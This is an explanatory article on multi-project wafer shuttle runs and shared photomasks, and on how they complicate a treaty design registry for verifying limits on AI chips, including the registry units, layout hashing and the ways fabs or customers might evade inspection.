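# Multi-project wafers and shared reticles in registries of chip designs

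## How many customers' designs come to share one mask set

A multi-project wafer is a silicon wafer that carries chip designs from several projects, usually from different customers, printed with one shared set of photomasks. A production run of these wafers is called a shuttle run because it leaves on a fixed date, and the foundry (a company that makes chips to other people's designs) sells space on it to customers who book in time. Universities, start-ups and established chip companies use shuttle runs to get a few dozen or a few hundred test chips without paying for their own masks. The best-known services are MOSIS in California, Europractice in Europe, and CyberShuttle from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

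Sharing mask sets complicates one idea for verifying an international agreement on AI chips, which is to keep a design registry. This is a record, open to treaty inspectors, of the designs and mask sets that a chip factory (a fab) may use. The registry is simplest when each mask set contains one design from one owner, but a mask set for a shuttle run contains many designs from many owners.

### Masks, fields and dies

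A fab builds a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that measures 300 mm across for advanced chips. For each layer, a machine called a scanner projects the pattern from a flat plate, called a photomask or reticle, onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The scanner prints one rectangle, called the field, then shifts and prints it again until copies cover the wafer. The standard mask is 6 inches square and the standard field is 26 by 33 mm, according to *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). After the last layer, a saw cuts the wafer into individual unpackaged chips, called dies.

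A 300 mm wafer has enough area for 82 full fields, but it holds fewer because rectangles fit badly against a round edge. Whatever is in the field is therefore printed dozens of times on every wafer. A large AI processor fills nearly the whole field, while a small chip may appear in it many times. Shuttle runs depend on the fact that the optics allow different designs in the same field.

The newest "high-NA" scanners from the Dutch manufacturer ASML have a smaller field of 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual area. In September 2026 ASML and TSMC announced a plan to move to 12-inch masks, which would let these scanners expose the largest data-centre chips in one shot, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*. For now, customers can share a field of at most 26 by 33 mm.

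Customers share mask sets because masks are expensive. Each layer needs at least one mask, and the masks for one wafer make up its mask set. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura says some mask sets had more than 100 masks before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light came into use at around the 7 nm generation. EUV lowered the count because it takes one exposure to print patterns that need two or three with the older light.

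SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the price of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90 to 45 nm generations, above $1 million at 28 nm, above $10 million at 7 nm, and heading for $40 million at 3 nm. Lecture slides by Baas, who teaches chip design at the University of California, Davis, give similar figures from AMD's technology chief in 2016: $2 million at 28 nm, $4 million at 14 or 16 nm, and $8 to 10 million at 7 nm. Prices fall as a generation ages. A 45 nm set cost over a million dollars at launch and costs far less now, according to an industry executive in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, so a 7 nm set may well cost less today than these figures.

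None of these sums depends on how many chips the customer wants, so a university that needs fifty has to buy the same masks as a phone maker that needs fifty million. Sharing a mask set lowers the price for each customer. TSMC advertises savings of up to 90% on prototyping on its *CyberShuttle* page, and Europractice's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) puts the cost at 5 to 10% of a run for one dedicated customer. Each customer pays for a slot, the rectangle that one submission occupies within the shared field. Slots are still expensive at advanced nodes. Europractice lists GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process at a standard price of €27,500 per square millimetre.

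### One 7 nm run, from booking to delivery

Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) gives the dates of a 7 nm run in TSMC's Fab 15 in April 2026. Europractice acts as a broker, collecting designs from universities, research institutes and their spinouts and passing them to TSMC, which owns the shuttle. Europractice lists the run as 10086, and TSMC lists it as TMWB84.

Customers had to reserve by 23 December 2025, fifteen weeks before the masks went into production. For most processes a reservation is a commercial matter, but TSMC reviews and approves access at 7 nm, according to Europractice's *Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping* (2026). To hold a slot, a broker mostly needs to know the design's geometry and voltages. Muse Semiconductor, an American broker that deals only with TSMC, asks for the process, the metal option, the width and height of the die, the supply voltages and a few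 similar details, but not what the chip is for.

The signed quotation or purchase order was due on 6 February, and the trial layout, which the schedule calls a dry run, was due on 11 March. Customers submit a layout as a GDSII file, the standard format that lists a chip's shapes layer by layer. Europractice runs extensive design-rule and electrical checks on every submission. These checks catch shapes that the fab cannot print reliably and circuits with wiring faults, but they do not review the chip's purpose.

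The final layout was due on 5 April, or two weeks earlier for designs with blocks licensed from another company. That company sends its blocks to a merge team at TSMC, which inserts them into the customer's layout, so the customer's own file may lack parts of the chip.

Tape-out, the release of final layout data for mask making, followed on 7 April. According to a 2018 presentation by Muse Semiconductor, TSMC then starts to merge the databases, make the masks and manufacture the wafers. So the foundry assembles the shared field, but brokers also combine designs within individual slots. Foundries set a minimum slot size, and many academic designs are much smaller, so since 2003 Europractice has bought standard slots and resold them in pieces under the name mini@sic. Muse does the same with what it calls a shared block. It finds the participants, reserves the area, combines their layouts and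 submits the result to TSMC.

The set of designs on a shuttle can change until shortly before tape-out. Muse's customers may cancel or reschedule without charge up to its final layout deadline, seven days before tape-out. Europractice warns that several TSMC shuttles are "extremely loaded" and keeps a waiting list where necessary, so a design that drops out may make room for another.

The number of designs in a field depends on the foundry. According to its *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Shuttle Program*, Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, divides each field into up to 16 tiles of 5 by 5 mm and keeps some of them for its own research and for test structures that monitor the process. TSMC's fields can hold more designs. In Muse's 2018 price list, the minimum slot was 12 mm² for a 65 nm process and 9 mm² for a 40 nm one. Dividing the full field by those sizes gives at most 71 and 95 slots,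 without allowing for the lanes where the saw cuts. The typical number is probably far lower. TSMC reports hundreds of multi-project wafers and thousands of devices since 1998, which would be roughly ten designs per run, though both figures are too imprecise to give a reliable average.

Then the wafers spend about four months in production. Europractice estimated shipment for 6 August, 121 days after tape-out. On the same schedule, an old 0.13 µm process takes 62 days.

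Customers do not normally cut the wafer themselves. Tower's fee covers mask preparation, wafer processing, thinning and standard sawing. Europractice's schedule for TSMC includes working days for sawing but does not name the company that does it. Europractice also lists a $6 charge for each additional die produced by cutting a slot further. A customer can ask Muse for a whole wafer instead of loose dies, but the other customers' projects are first removed from it. Muse says the wafer can then be electrically probed but not processed further.

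In August, Europractice delivers a small box of dies, unpackaged and untested unless the customer pays extra. Its activity report gives 20 to 50 dies as the typical number across all its foundries. Its TSMC shipment dates hold for orders of fewer than 200 dies, and a larger order can add one to three weeks. Among other suppliers, Muse delivers 100 dies from 300 mm wafers and 40 from 200 mm wafers, Tower delivers about 60, and GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program* includes up to 100 in the base fee.

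Muse customers can order more dies for up to six months after the initial shipment, with a minimum order of 300 for a process whose standard quantity is 100. To fill such an order, someone must either have kept finished silicon or be able to print more.

### From MOSIS to CyberShuttle

Shared masks are older than the commercial foundry business. Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, taught a chip design course at MIT in 1978 and the following year organised a demonstration in which students at several universities had their designs made together. The Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California turned the method into a service. In its first trial run, in August 1980, it packed 65 projects from eight organisations into 18 dies, so masks, dies and projects already did not correspond one to one.

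The MOSIS service began regular work in 1981 with money from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. At the time, making an experimental chip meant paying tens of thousands of dollars for an entire wafer, according to Lee in *MOSIS 2.0's First Year*. MOSIS charged each customer only for the part of the wafer it needed. MOSIS 2.0's *About Us* records 1,706 designs in the twelve months to June 1985. Two years later, the service was working with 13 mask makers and seven foundries. At TSMC today, by contrast, the foundry itself merges the layouts and makes the masks.

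According to *The vision of MOSIS 2.0* (Lee, 2024), MOSIS filled around 3,000 orders a year at its peak and delivered more than 60,000 designs over four decades. Its customers included over 50 US government laboratories and agencies, 800 colleges and universities in the US and abroad, and more than 100 companies.

Its successor, MOSIS 2.0, started in 2023 and took its first outside customers in the summer of 2024. It still sells places on other companies' silicon shuttles. *MPW Services* lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and Tower, with processes from 12 to 350 nm. But much of its new effort goes into compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride, which suit radio and power electronics. Its next advertised tape-out, on 15 December 2026, is for a gallium nitride process at HRL Laboratories that is unsuitable for AI processors.

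The non-profit service CMP started in Grenoble, France, in the same year as MOSIS. Baas gives its turnaround as 11 weeks for ordinary chips and 16 to 24 for advanced ones, including two to three weeks for cutting and packaging. Europractice reported that CMP later had to stop working with three of its suppliers for administrative reasons, and that a new service, CIME-P, took over that role in October 2022. Europractice grew out of EUROCHIP, a programme the European Commission started in 1989 to give 50 universities design software and a way to have chips made. It took its present name and form in 1995, when partners with industrial customers joined.

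Europractice publishes the number of designs it handles each year:

| Year | Designs submitted |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 985 |
| 2023 | 813 |
| 2024 | 837 |
| 2025 | 753 |

The figures come from Europractice's *Activity Report 2021* (2022), Europractice (2024), Europractice's *Activity Report 2024* (2025) and the 2025 report. The first decline in a decade came in 2022, which is missing from the table. Europractice attributed it partly to the trouble at CMP and partly to geopolitics, which ended its dealings with Russia and restricted those with China. The drop in 2025 may have a less worrying cause, since Europe has begun to send start-ups and small companies to a separate platform, EuroCDP, and Europractice now concentrates on universities and research institutes.

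Very few of these designs use a process close to an AI accelerator's, so few would need checking by anyone worried about AI chips on shared masks. A third of Europractice's users design for processes between 0.11 and 0.35 µm, which were new in the 1990s and early 2000s. The 65 nm process and closely related ones accounted for 172 designs in 2025. Four universities made prototypes at 7 nm, the smallest generation on offer, for the first time that year, and the 2026 calendar has only two 7 nm runs.

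TSMC started its CyberShuttle service in 1998. It now covers processes from 0.5 µm to 2 nm and runs up to ten shuttles a month, or at most 120 shared mask sets a year. Companies use it to try out a new product, or to check that a circuit block or cell library works in a given process, before they commit to their own masks. The processes covered include those used to make leading AI processors, and customers need not be academic or go through a broker.

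### Four arrangements that look alike

People use "shared mask" to mean several different things, and the differences matter to anyone trying to infer the number of designs or owners from a plate.

| Arrangement | What one mask carries | Customers | What a customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-project wafer | One layer of many separate designs, side by side | Usually several | Tens to a few hundred dies of its own design |
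| Multi-project chip | One layer of a die that contains many projects | One or several | Copies of the whole die, other people's circuits included |
| Multi-layer mask | Several layers of one product | One | A few wafers, with a few hundred dies |
| Dedicated mask set | One layer of one product | One | As many wafers as it orders |

The saw that separates projects on a multi-project wafer cannot separate those on a multi-project chip, because they share one die. ClassIC, a programme that Europractice is piloting for undergraduates, puts circuits by several students into a single die with a common seal ring, the protective border around a chip's edge. Tiny Tapeout, a service for hobbyists and students, puts up to 512 designs on a chip and connects them through an electronic switch, so every participant receives everyone else's circuits along with their own.

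A multi-layer mask, which Europractice calls a multi-level mask, saves money even when only one customer uses it. The mask maker puts a different layer of the same chip in each quadrant of a plate, and the fab exposes one quadrant at a time, so a chip that would need 40 masks needs only 10. However, the chip must fit in a quarter of the exposure field. For a 26 by 33 mm field, that is about 215 mm², too small for a processor that fills most of a field. Europractice offers the technique at the foundries IHP and X-FAB for customers whose chips are too large or whose orders are too big for a shuttle. Under certain conditions, the same masks can later be used for low-volume production.

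Mass production ordinarily uses a dedicated mask set. Its field may hold one large die or many copies of a small one, but every die is the same product. Customers often prototype on a shuttle first. Once the prototype works, Europractice can arrange a full mask set for the design and the first engineering wafers from it. Dies of the same design will then have come from two mask sets, one of which also carried other customers' designs.

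## What a design registry is for and how a shared mask set breaks its assumptions

An international agreement that limits AI training needs a way to track the chips used for it. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the fab, or control which designs the fab may print. Writers on verification have worked out in some detail how to count chips, but have hardly worked out how to control designs.

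### What treaty proposals ask of chip fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴.

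Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or might make them, from processor and memory fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors could then follow each new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared facility. Any plant they cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The drafters have not written the annex that would specify the monitoring methods and precisely define an AI chip.

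That definition matters a lot in a fab with many customers. Article VI restricts the sale of AI chips but lets member states trade freely in other advanced chips, which the treaty defines as those made at 28 nm or finer. Someone therefore has to decide whether each design is an AI chip. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for now, because current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But they also call production monitoring complicated, because it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward appearance. A die from a shuttle run is harder to classify than a finished product because it usually arrives bare. Manufacturers attach the memory only during packaging, so an inspector would have to find the memory connections and matrix circuits in the layout.

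Article VIII gives inspectors another reason to look at designs, because it restricts certain research, including the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips. Fifty prototype dies from a shuttle run could therefore be evidence of restricted research even if their combined computing power is trivial.

Other proposals come closer to a registry without describing one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says fab inspections might confirm, for example, that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips or that it makes only authorised designs. It requires neither. Still, a rule about authorised designs implies a list of them, which would in effect be a design registry. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of fab inspections as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort.

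*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry of chip factories rather than chip designs. Companies at key points in the supply chain would register their plants and document each transfer of components. Inspectors would check each fab's capacity, audit its inventory, interview its employees and look for unauthorised production.

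Scher and Thiergart also suggest that international inspectors review chip designs and then test a few randomly chosen finished chips. An agreement might require every AI chip to contain a security mechanism, such as one that reports the chip's location, and the inspections would help other states check that the designer had not sabotaged the mechanism. The review starts with a chip that everyone agrees is an AI chip, so it would not find one that its maker had declared to be something else.

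Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This may work for a whole fab, but a few shuttle wafers would fall within the margin of error.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts methods from nuclear inspections to show what is feasible, not to recommend a policy. Instruments on the chip-making machines would record production levels, and inspectors would monitor the fab's purchases of materials and everything entering or leaving the site. The scheme also includes "design information verification", a nuclear term for checking the layout of a building (not a chip), in this case to find secret rooms that might hold undeclared machines. The instruments could count exposures on a shuttle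 wafer as easily as on any other, but the count would not reveal what was in the exposure field.

Articles II to VII of the draft treaty do not mention shuttle runs, shared masks or a registry of mask sets. Neither do Baker's scheme for fabs, the papers by Barnett and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues, or the entries on fabs in Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of mechanisms. All of these sources date from 2025 or earlier, and other proposals may cover shuttles.

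The omission is understandable, because mass production accounts for nearly all AI computing power. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. But TSMC's shuttle service also covers the 5 nm generation.

### Why the draft treaty sets its limit at 16 chips

The draft treaty requires monitoring only for a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format FP16. The limit is 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 1,280 GB of memory attached to the chips. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the machines that hold them exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second,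 or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task.

Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility and under monitoring, but a set of exactly 16 H100s would not be covered. Member states would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters, listing the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Because chips enter this register only after they are installed, it could not show that a fab had printed chips that never reached a cluster.

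Scher and colleagues chose 16 mainly because of how long a forbidden training run would take. They assume that the chips work in the 8-bit format FP8 and reach half of their theoretical speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so the two assumptions cancel out and each chip delivers about 989 trillion operations per second. For 16 chips:

16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

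At that rate, somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could perform 10²² operations, the level that requires monitoring, in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, or two years, which the drafters consider "somewhat impractical".

The drafters also chose this limit because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any hobbyist would cross it by accident. Small clusters are also hard to find. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although they accept that the treaty might one day need one, such as eight H100s.

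There are reasons to think that smaller numbers of chips will come to matter, which would make shuttle runs more important. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a task that needs 16 chips today would need between five and six after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one reason they also want to restrict research on algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume as a precaution that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case the rules must reach small sites as well as large ones.

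Chips below the limit would face only light controls. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when somebody assembles a new cluster. The drafters decided against registering every loose chip, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. That expectation depends on monitoring fabs. If a shuttle run could supply untracked chips, there would be more loose chips than the drafters expect.

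### Existing registers of chip layouts

Governments have kept registers of chip layouts since the 1980s to protect owners against copying. Under the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, the owner of a layout, which the law calls a mask work, can register it with the Copyright Office and receive ten years of protection. The owner must apply within two years of first selling the chip or lose that protection.

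For a chip already on the market, the Copyright Office's regulations require four specimens and an image of every layer. The specimens may be defective as long as taking them apart would still reveal the layout. The images can be plots, photographs or transparent overlays, magnified at least 20 times. That minimum dates from an earlier era of chipmaking. At 20 times, a line 50 nm wide would measure a thousandth of a millimetre on paper.

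Owners can keep trade secrets out of the deposit. If the chip is on sale and has at least five layers, they may withhold the full images of up to two layers in every five. They submit instead either the design data for those layers on microfilm or images with the secret parts blocked out, as long as more is visible than hidden. If the chip is not yet on sale, they may withhold any layer on similar terms. Most prototypes from shuttle runs would fall under this looser rule.

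Specimens would be useful in a treaty registry because inspectors could compare a suspicious die with a reference chip. The law also offers a precedent for a deposit that reveals most of a layout and conceals the rest, although a treaty registry could hardly let the owner choose which layers to hide.

In other respects the register is a poor model. Registration is voluntary and can come long after the chip goes on sale, whereas treaty inspectors would want an entry before the fab makes the masks. The Copyright Office does not test what a chip can do. Despite the name "mask work", each entry covers one owner's layout in a chip, not the plates that printed it. Ten customers on a shuttle run could register ten layouts, and the register would not show that they had shared a mask set. China, the other leading power in the draft treaty, has had its own register of chip layouts since 2001, also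 to protect intellectual property.

### What a simple registry takes for granted

In the simplest registry for a treaty, the customer would file the layout, the customer's name and the chip's purpose before a fab makes a mask set. Inspectors would approve or reject the entry. The fab would then report how many wafers it has printed with the mask set, and inspectors would multiply that number by the number of dies on each wafer.

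This procedure assumes that a mask set carries one design, that the design has one owner and one purpose, and that the number of chips can be calculated from the number of wafers. A dedicated mask set usually meets all of these assumptions.

A shuttle run breaks the assumption that each mask set holds one design, and even a single slot may hold several. Approving the mask set would therefore no longer amount to approving a design.

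Random tests on finished chips also become less informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory could strip a sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer and compare it with the claimed layout. In mass production, any chip can represent the others. But if a shuttle wafer carries ten designs in equal numbers and inspectors draw five dies at random, the chance that they miss a particular design is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Inspectors with a map of the field could take a die from every slot, but the test destroys the die, and a Europractice customer may have ordered only twenty.

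The assumption of a single owner also fails, and it is not obvious who should file the entry. Where TSMC inserts licensed blocks into a layout, the customer's entry could be incomplete even if nobody has lied. Only the foundry is sure to have the layout of the whole reticle field.

One shared mask set can carry a radio chip, a sensor and an AI accelerator, so no single label describes its purpose. If inspectors object to one design before tape-out, the foundry can still drop it. Once the masks exist, inspectors must either let the fab print that design or hold up every other customer on the run. They would want to decide early, but customers can withdraw late, so the list of designs may not be final until the last week before tape-out.

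The assumption that output can be counted still partly holds. If a fab has exposed the full field 500 times, it has printed 500 copies of whatever is in each slot, and inspectors can use this as an upper limit. But the number of dies printed no longer indicates the number delivered. One customer may order 40 dies and another 200, while the scanner prints the same number for both. A wafer count does not show who keeps or destroys the extra dies.

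### Three ways to break the rules

Cheating on a shuttle run can take three forms, and each calls for different evidence.

An unregistered slot is a rectangle in the shared field whose design has no registry entry. Inspectors could find it by comparing the complete mask data with the list of registered slots, without understanding any of the circuits. They would need to include any areas that the foundry keeps for itself, as Tower does, because exempt areas would be the obvious place to hide a design.

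A slot may have a registry entry that is false. The customer may have filed a different layout from the one on the mask, which comparing the shapes would reveal. But if the layout is genuine and only the stated purpose or customer is false, the shapes will match. To detect an AI accelerator filed as a video processor, for example, an inspector has to work out what the circuits do. Misdescribed chips pose the same difficulty for US export rules for foundries.

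A fab can make more dies of a registered design than it declares, even when the design's entry is complete and truthful. It might print extra wafers with the same masks or keep the surplus from an ordinary run. It might also set the scanner to expose only one slot, much as fabs already expose one quadrant of a multi-layer mask at a time. Comparing layouts does not reveal the extra dies, since every die matches its entry, so inspectors need an account of all the wafers and dies, including the rejects. Article V of the draft treaty has a suitable rule, under which broken and surplus AI chips count as working chips until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction.

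Undeclared chips matter in proportion to the computing power they add, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a natural benchmark for them. An unregistered or misdescribed design can matter even if only one die works, because the owner can learn from the prototype and later order a dedicated mask set, perhaps at another fab. The design work may itself be a violation under Article VIII.

A company could also combine these methods by registering an accelerator as a video processor and then obtaining extra wafers. Inspectors who discovered the wafers but not the false registration would conclude that they had found surplus video processors.

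## What counts as one design when the mask is shared

On a shuttle run, one project does not correspond to one layout file and one mask set, so the people who set up a registry would have to choose whether an entry describes a project, a layout file or a mask set.

### Five possible units

| An entry could name | What inspectors could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The project, with its owner and purpose | A forbidden customer or purpose | A different layout made under an approved name |
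| The layout file that the customer submits | Later changes to the customer's own shapes | Circuits that the foundry adds, and copies on other mask sets |
| The slot, meaning one rectangle on one mask set | Any part of the field that nobody has declared | Several designs inside one rectangle, and extra wafers |
| The mask set | A whole run that nobody has declared | Which designs it carries and who owns them |
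| The wafer lot, a batch that moves through the fab together | Extra wafers | Everything about the designs |

A project is too loose a unit for counting designs, because one project can have more than one layout. Early in 2025 Efabless, the company that ran shuttles for the hobbyist service Tiny Tapeout, shut down and left several of the service's chips unfinished. In its customer FAQ, Tiny Tapeout (2025) describes how it moved most of the digital designs to a process at the foundry IHP, and also sent most of them to a shuttle that the software company Cadence was running on SkyWater's 130 nm process. Many projects therefore acquired a second layout with different transistors and wiring, and a single registry entry for such a project would not have described either layout.

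A layout file is precise, but it can appear on more than one mask set. Tiny Tapeout shipped its sixth chip to customers in December 2024, according to its list of runs, and then submitted the same chip again to Cadence's shuttle. An inspector with only the file could not tell how many mask sets could print it.

Mask sets and wafer lots are useful for counting, but only the slot identifies a design. Each slot has a fixed place on a particular mask set, so an inspector can see whether any part of the field lacks a registry entry.

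A registry can start by having each entry describe the final layout in one slot of one mask set. The entry can point to the project, its owner, and the wafer lots that the fab prints. If the same layout appears on a second mask set, it gets a second entry that refers to the first.

### Why the customer's file is not what the fab prints

The "final layout" in that definition differs from the file that the customer sends.

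The biggest difference comes from the licensed circuit blocks that TSMC's merge team inserts. According to Europractice, if the team finds an error after merging, even a typo or a missing file, TSMC asks for the whole merge to be redone. A design can therefore go through several merged versions in its last two weeks, but only one reaches the masks.

The customer's file may lack the insides of the standard cells, the small ready-made layouts, each performing a simple logic function, that engineers combine to build digital circuits. Europractice now lets customers see inside TSMC's cells, but only if they have firm plans to make a chip and TSMC approves, which can take three months. Customers without that access work with only the cells' outlines and connection points. Their file for a mostly digital chip, such as an AI accelerator, could lack most of the transistors.

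Whether customers receive the full layout of memory blocks varies between foundries. For blocks in processes from the Taiwanese foundry UMC, Europractice gives the customer only the views needed for design work, according to its *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*. It has the full layout generated at the tape-out deadline and merges it itself. CERN ASIC Support's *Integration of non OA IP blocks into a digital on top design flow* (2026) explains that chip designers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, do get the layouts of many foundry memory blocks. A registry therefore cannot assume that customer files are either complete or incomplete, and each entry would have to list the blocks that someone other than the customer supplied.

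The foundry also shrinks some layouts. For its small TSMC slots, Europractice gives the area on silicon as 0.81 of the drawn area at 28 and 40 nm, and 0.9604 at 16 nm, so lengths shrink by 10% and 2% respectively. A 28 nm chip drawn at 10 by 10 mm therefore measures 9 by 9 mm on silicon. An inspector who compared it with the customer's file would find a mismatch even if nothing had been misreported. Europractice bases its prices on the area on silicon for these TSMC slots, but on the size before shrinking for GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. An entry should give both sizes and the factor between them.

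Masks also contain filler, which is shapes with no electrical function that the designer or the foundry adds to empty areas of the layout. Fabs polish the wafer flat between layers, and this works badly if some areas are crowded and others empty. Europractice tells TSMC customers to add filler even in the scribe line, the lane where the saw cuts, if the chip goes onto 300 mm wafers. An inspector who compared the mask to a layout without filler would find many undeclared shapes, and a small hidden circuit would be hard to notice among them.

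The last changes make the pattern printable. *From GDSII to Wafer* (Qiao, Luo and Guo, 2026) describes these steps for superconducting quantum chips, but ordinary chips go through much the same sequence. Light bends around small features, so sharp corners on the mask print rounded and the ends of lines print too short. Software corrects for this by distorting the mask in the opposite direction, for example by adding small squares at the corners. Other software then cuts complicated shapes into the rectangles and trapezoids that a mask-writing machine can draw. The output includes a pattern for each mask and control files that specify the exposure dose, alignment and steps across the wafer.

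### When to take the fingerprint

A registry can identify the exact contents of a file by its hash, a short number, commonly 256 bits, that software calculates from the whole file. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but with a sound method nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same number. The registry can store the hash without storing the layout.

A hash the customer takes before submission covers a file that may lack most of the transistors. A hash of the mask-writing data would be closest to the physical plate, but those data are hard to read because they consist of distorted fragments, with one pattern per layer and all the customers' designs side by side.

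The best time to hash the layout is after the foundry has merged the blocks and added the filler but before it corrects for optical effects. The layout is then complete, and its shapes still look like the circuits the designer intended. The foundry should also hash the final mask-writing data, which takes almost no extra work, because inspectors will need to connect the readable layout to the plates.

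Two hashes alone would not show that the mask data came from the registered layout. For that, somebody must be able to repeat the steps in between, so the foundry would have to keep:

- the customer's original file, and every merged block with its supplier and version
- the merged layout, including the filler
- the scaling factor and the map of the field
- the settings and software versions used for optical correction and for cutting up the shapes
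- the finished mask data and control files.

Foundries guard their correction settings closely, and correcting a whole advanced chip takes a lot of computing. Inspectors could instead pick a few small windows at random and watch the foundry repeat the correction on its own machines. They would not need to see the neighbouring slots, because optical correction depends mainly on shapes within a few micrometres, and Europractice requires 80 µm of scribe line around TSMC designs. EUV scanners complicate this somewhat because their stray light spreads over millimetres, but a coarse map of the density of neighbouring patterns should be enough to account for it.

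Any change to a file produces a completely different hash. GDSII files record when they were last modified, so saving an unchanged layout again can change its hash. Two files can also store the same shapes differently, since one may list a repeated circuit a thousand times while the other describes it once and refers to it. A registry would need to convert each file to a standard form, without dates and with every shape written out in a fixed order, before calculating the hash. Repeating optical correction on different machines may also produce tiny differences, so inspectors should compare those results shape by shape and allow a small tolerance.

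The choice of hash function also matters, because a cheat could prepare two layouts with the same hash (a collision), register the harmless one and print the other. Researchers have produced two PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, a former standard. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that treaty parties combine several functions, so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. Each side could then contribute a function that it trusts.

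### Slots with several designs, and designs with several dies

One entry per slot works only if each slot holds one design, but slots often hold several. Europractice allows a TSMC customer to make a single reservation for several chips and asks for all of them in one GDSII file. If the chips differ, the customer puts a marker in the scribe line. Europractice charges a $1,000 checking fee for four or more independent designs in one submission, and €1,000 at the same threshold for UMC, X-FAB and the Belgian research centre imec. Billing records would therefore not reveal a slot with three designs. Counting reservations is also unreliable, because a customer may make several if its projects need different metal layers.

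Public records of open shuttles have the same gap. FOSS EDA Tools' *mpw 002* lists one such run slot by slot, and the entry for slot 34 is for a frame that holds up to 16 designs.

So each slot entry needs a list of what is inside. The natural item to list is the area within one seal ring, since a customer could saw it out and use it alone. The list should include every such area, even those the dicing plan leaves joined. For example, Europractice does not cut up its smallest TSMC slots, but a customer could do so after delivery.

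Tiny Tapeout is a harder case because hundreds of projects share one seal ring. On 30 November 2026 it closed submissions for two chips, one with 286 designs and the other with 211, according to its list of runs. Both are on the same shuttle, so two dies on one shared mask set will carry 497 projects. A single project can also have many authors. Tiny Tapeout's *TTSky25a submitted* reports that a 2025 chip includes a microcontroller that volunteers designed together from 60,000 standard cells.

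Requiring a full entry for each project would make inspectors sort through many trivial designs. The service's chip from May 2026 contains a guessing game, several traffic light controllers and a detector for the tune "Happy Birthday". It also contains circuits that multiply matrices, the central operation in AI, including one called Mini TPU v2, after Google's name for its AI processors. These are student exercises. IEEE UofT ASIC Team's *SimProc* (2025) describes a processor, designed for a Tiny Tapeout chip, that measures about 320 by 200 µm and has 64 bytes of memory. More than 13,000 circuits of that size would fit into a full exposure field.

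It would be sensible to register such a die once, in the name of the organisation that submits it, with a list of its projects attached. If inspectors skip the detailed review for designs below a certain size, that limit should then apply to the whole die rather than to each project. Otherwise, somebody could split an accelerator into hundreds of small "projects" and wire them together.

Tiny Tapeout already keeps records that a registry could copy. It publishes a map of each chip with the title and author of every project. It also builds a small read-only memory into the die. Tiny Tapeout's *Chip ROM* explains that this memory holds the name of the run and, since the fifth run, the hash of the online repository version used to make the chip. The memory identifies the whole chip, not a single project. It could not contain the hash of the finished layout, because the memory is part of that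 layout and writing the hash into it would change the layout's hash. An identifier on the die therefore has to be a serial number or refer to an earlier version of the data.

Some products pose the opposite problem, because a single die is only part of the device. AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator, has eight computing dies stacked on four communication dies, which connect to the memory. An inspector who identifies AI chips by their matrix circuits and memory connections would find only the matrix circuits on a computing die. The two kinds of die can come from different mask sets or different foundries, so no single slot entry would describe the accelerator.

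Each entry should therefore name any other dies that the customer plans to put in the same package, and inspectors should classify the package as a whole. A dishonest customer could leave them out, but dies that exchange a lot of data need densely packed contacts. If the entry names no other die, an inspector could ask what those contacts are for.

### Opening one slot without opening the others

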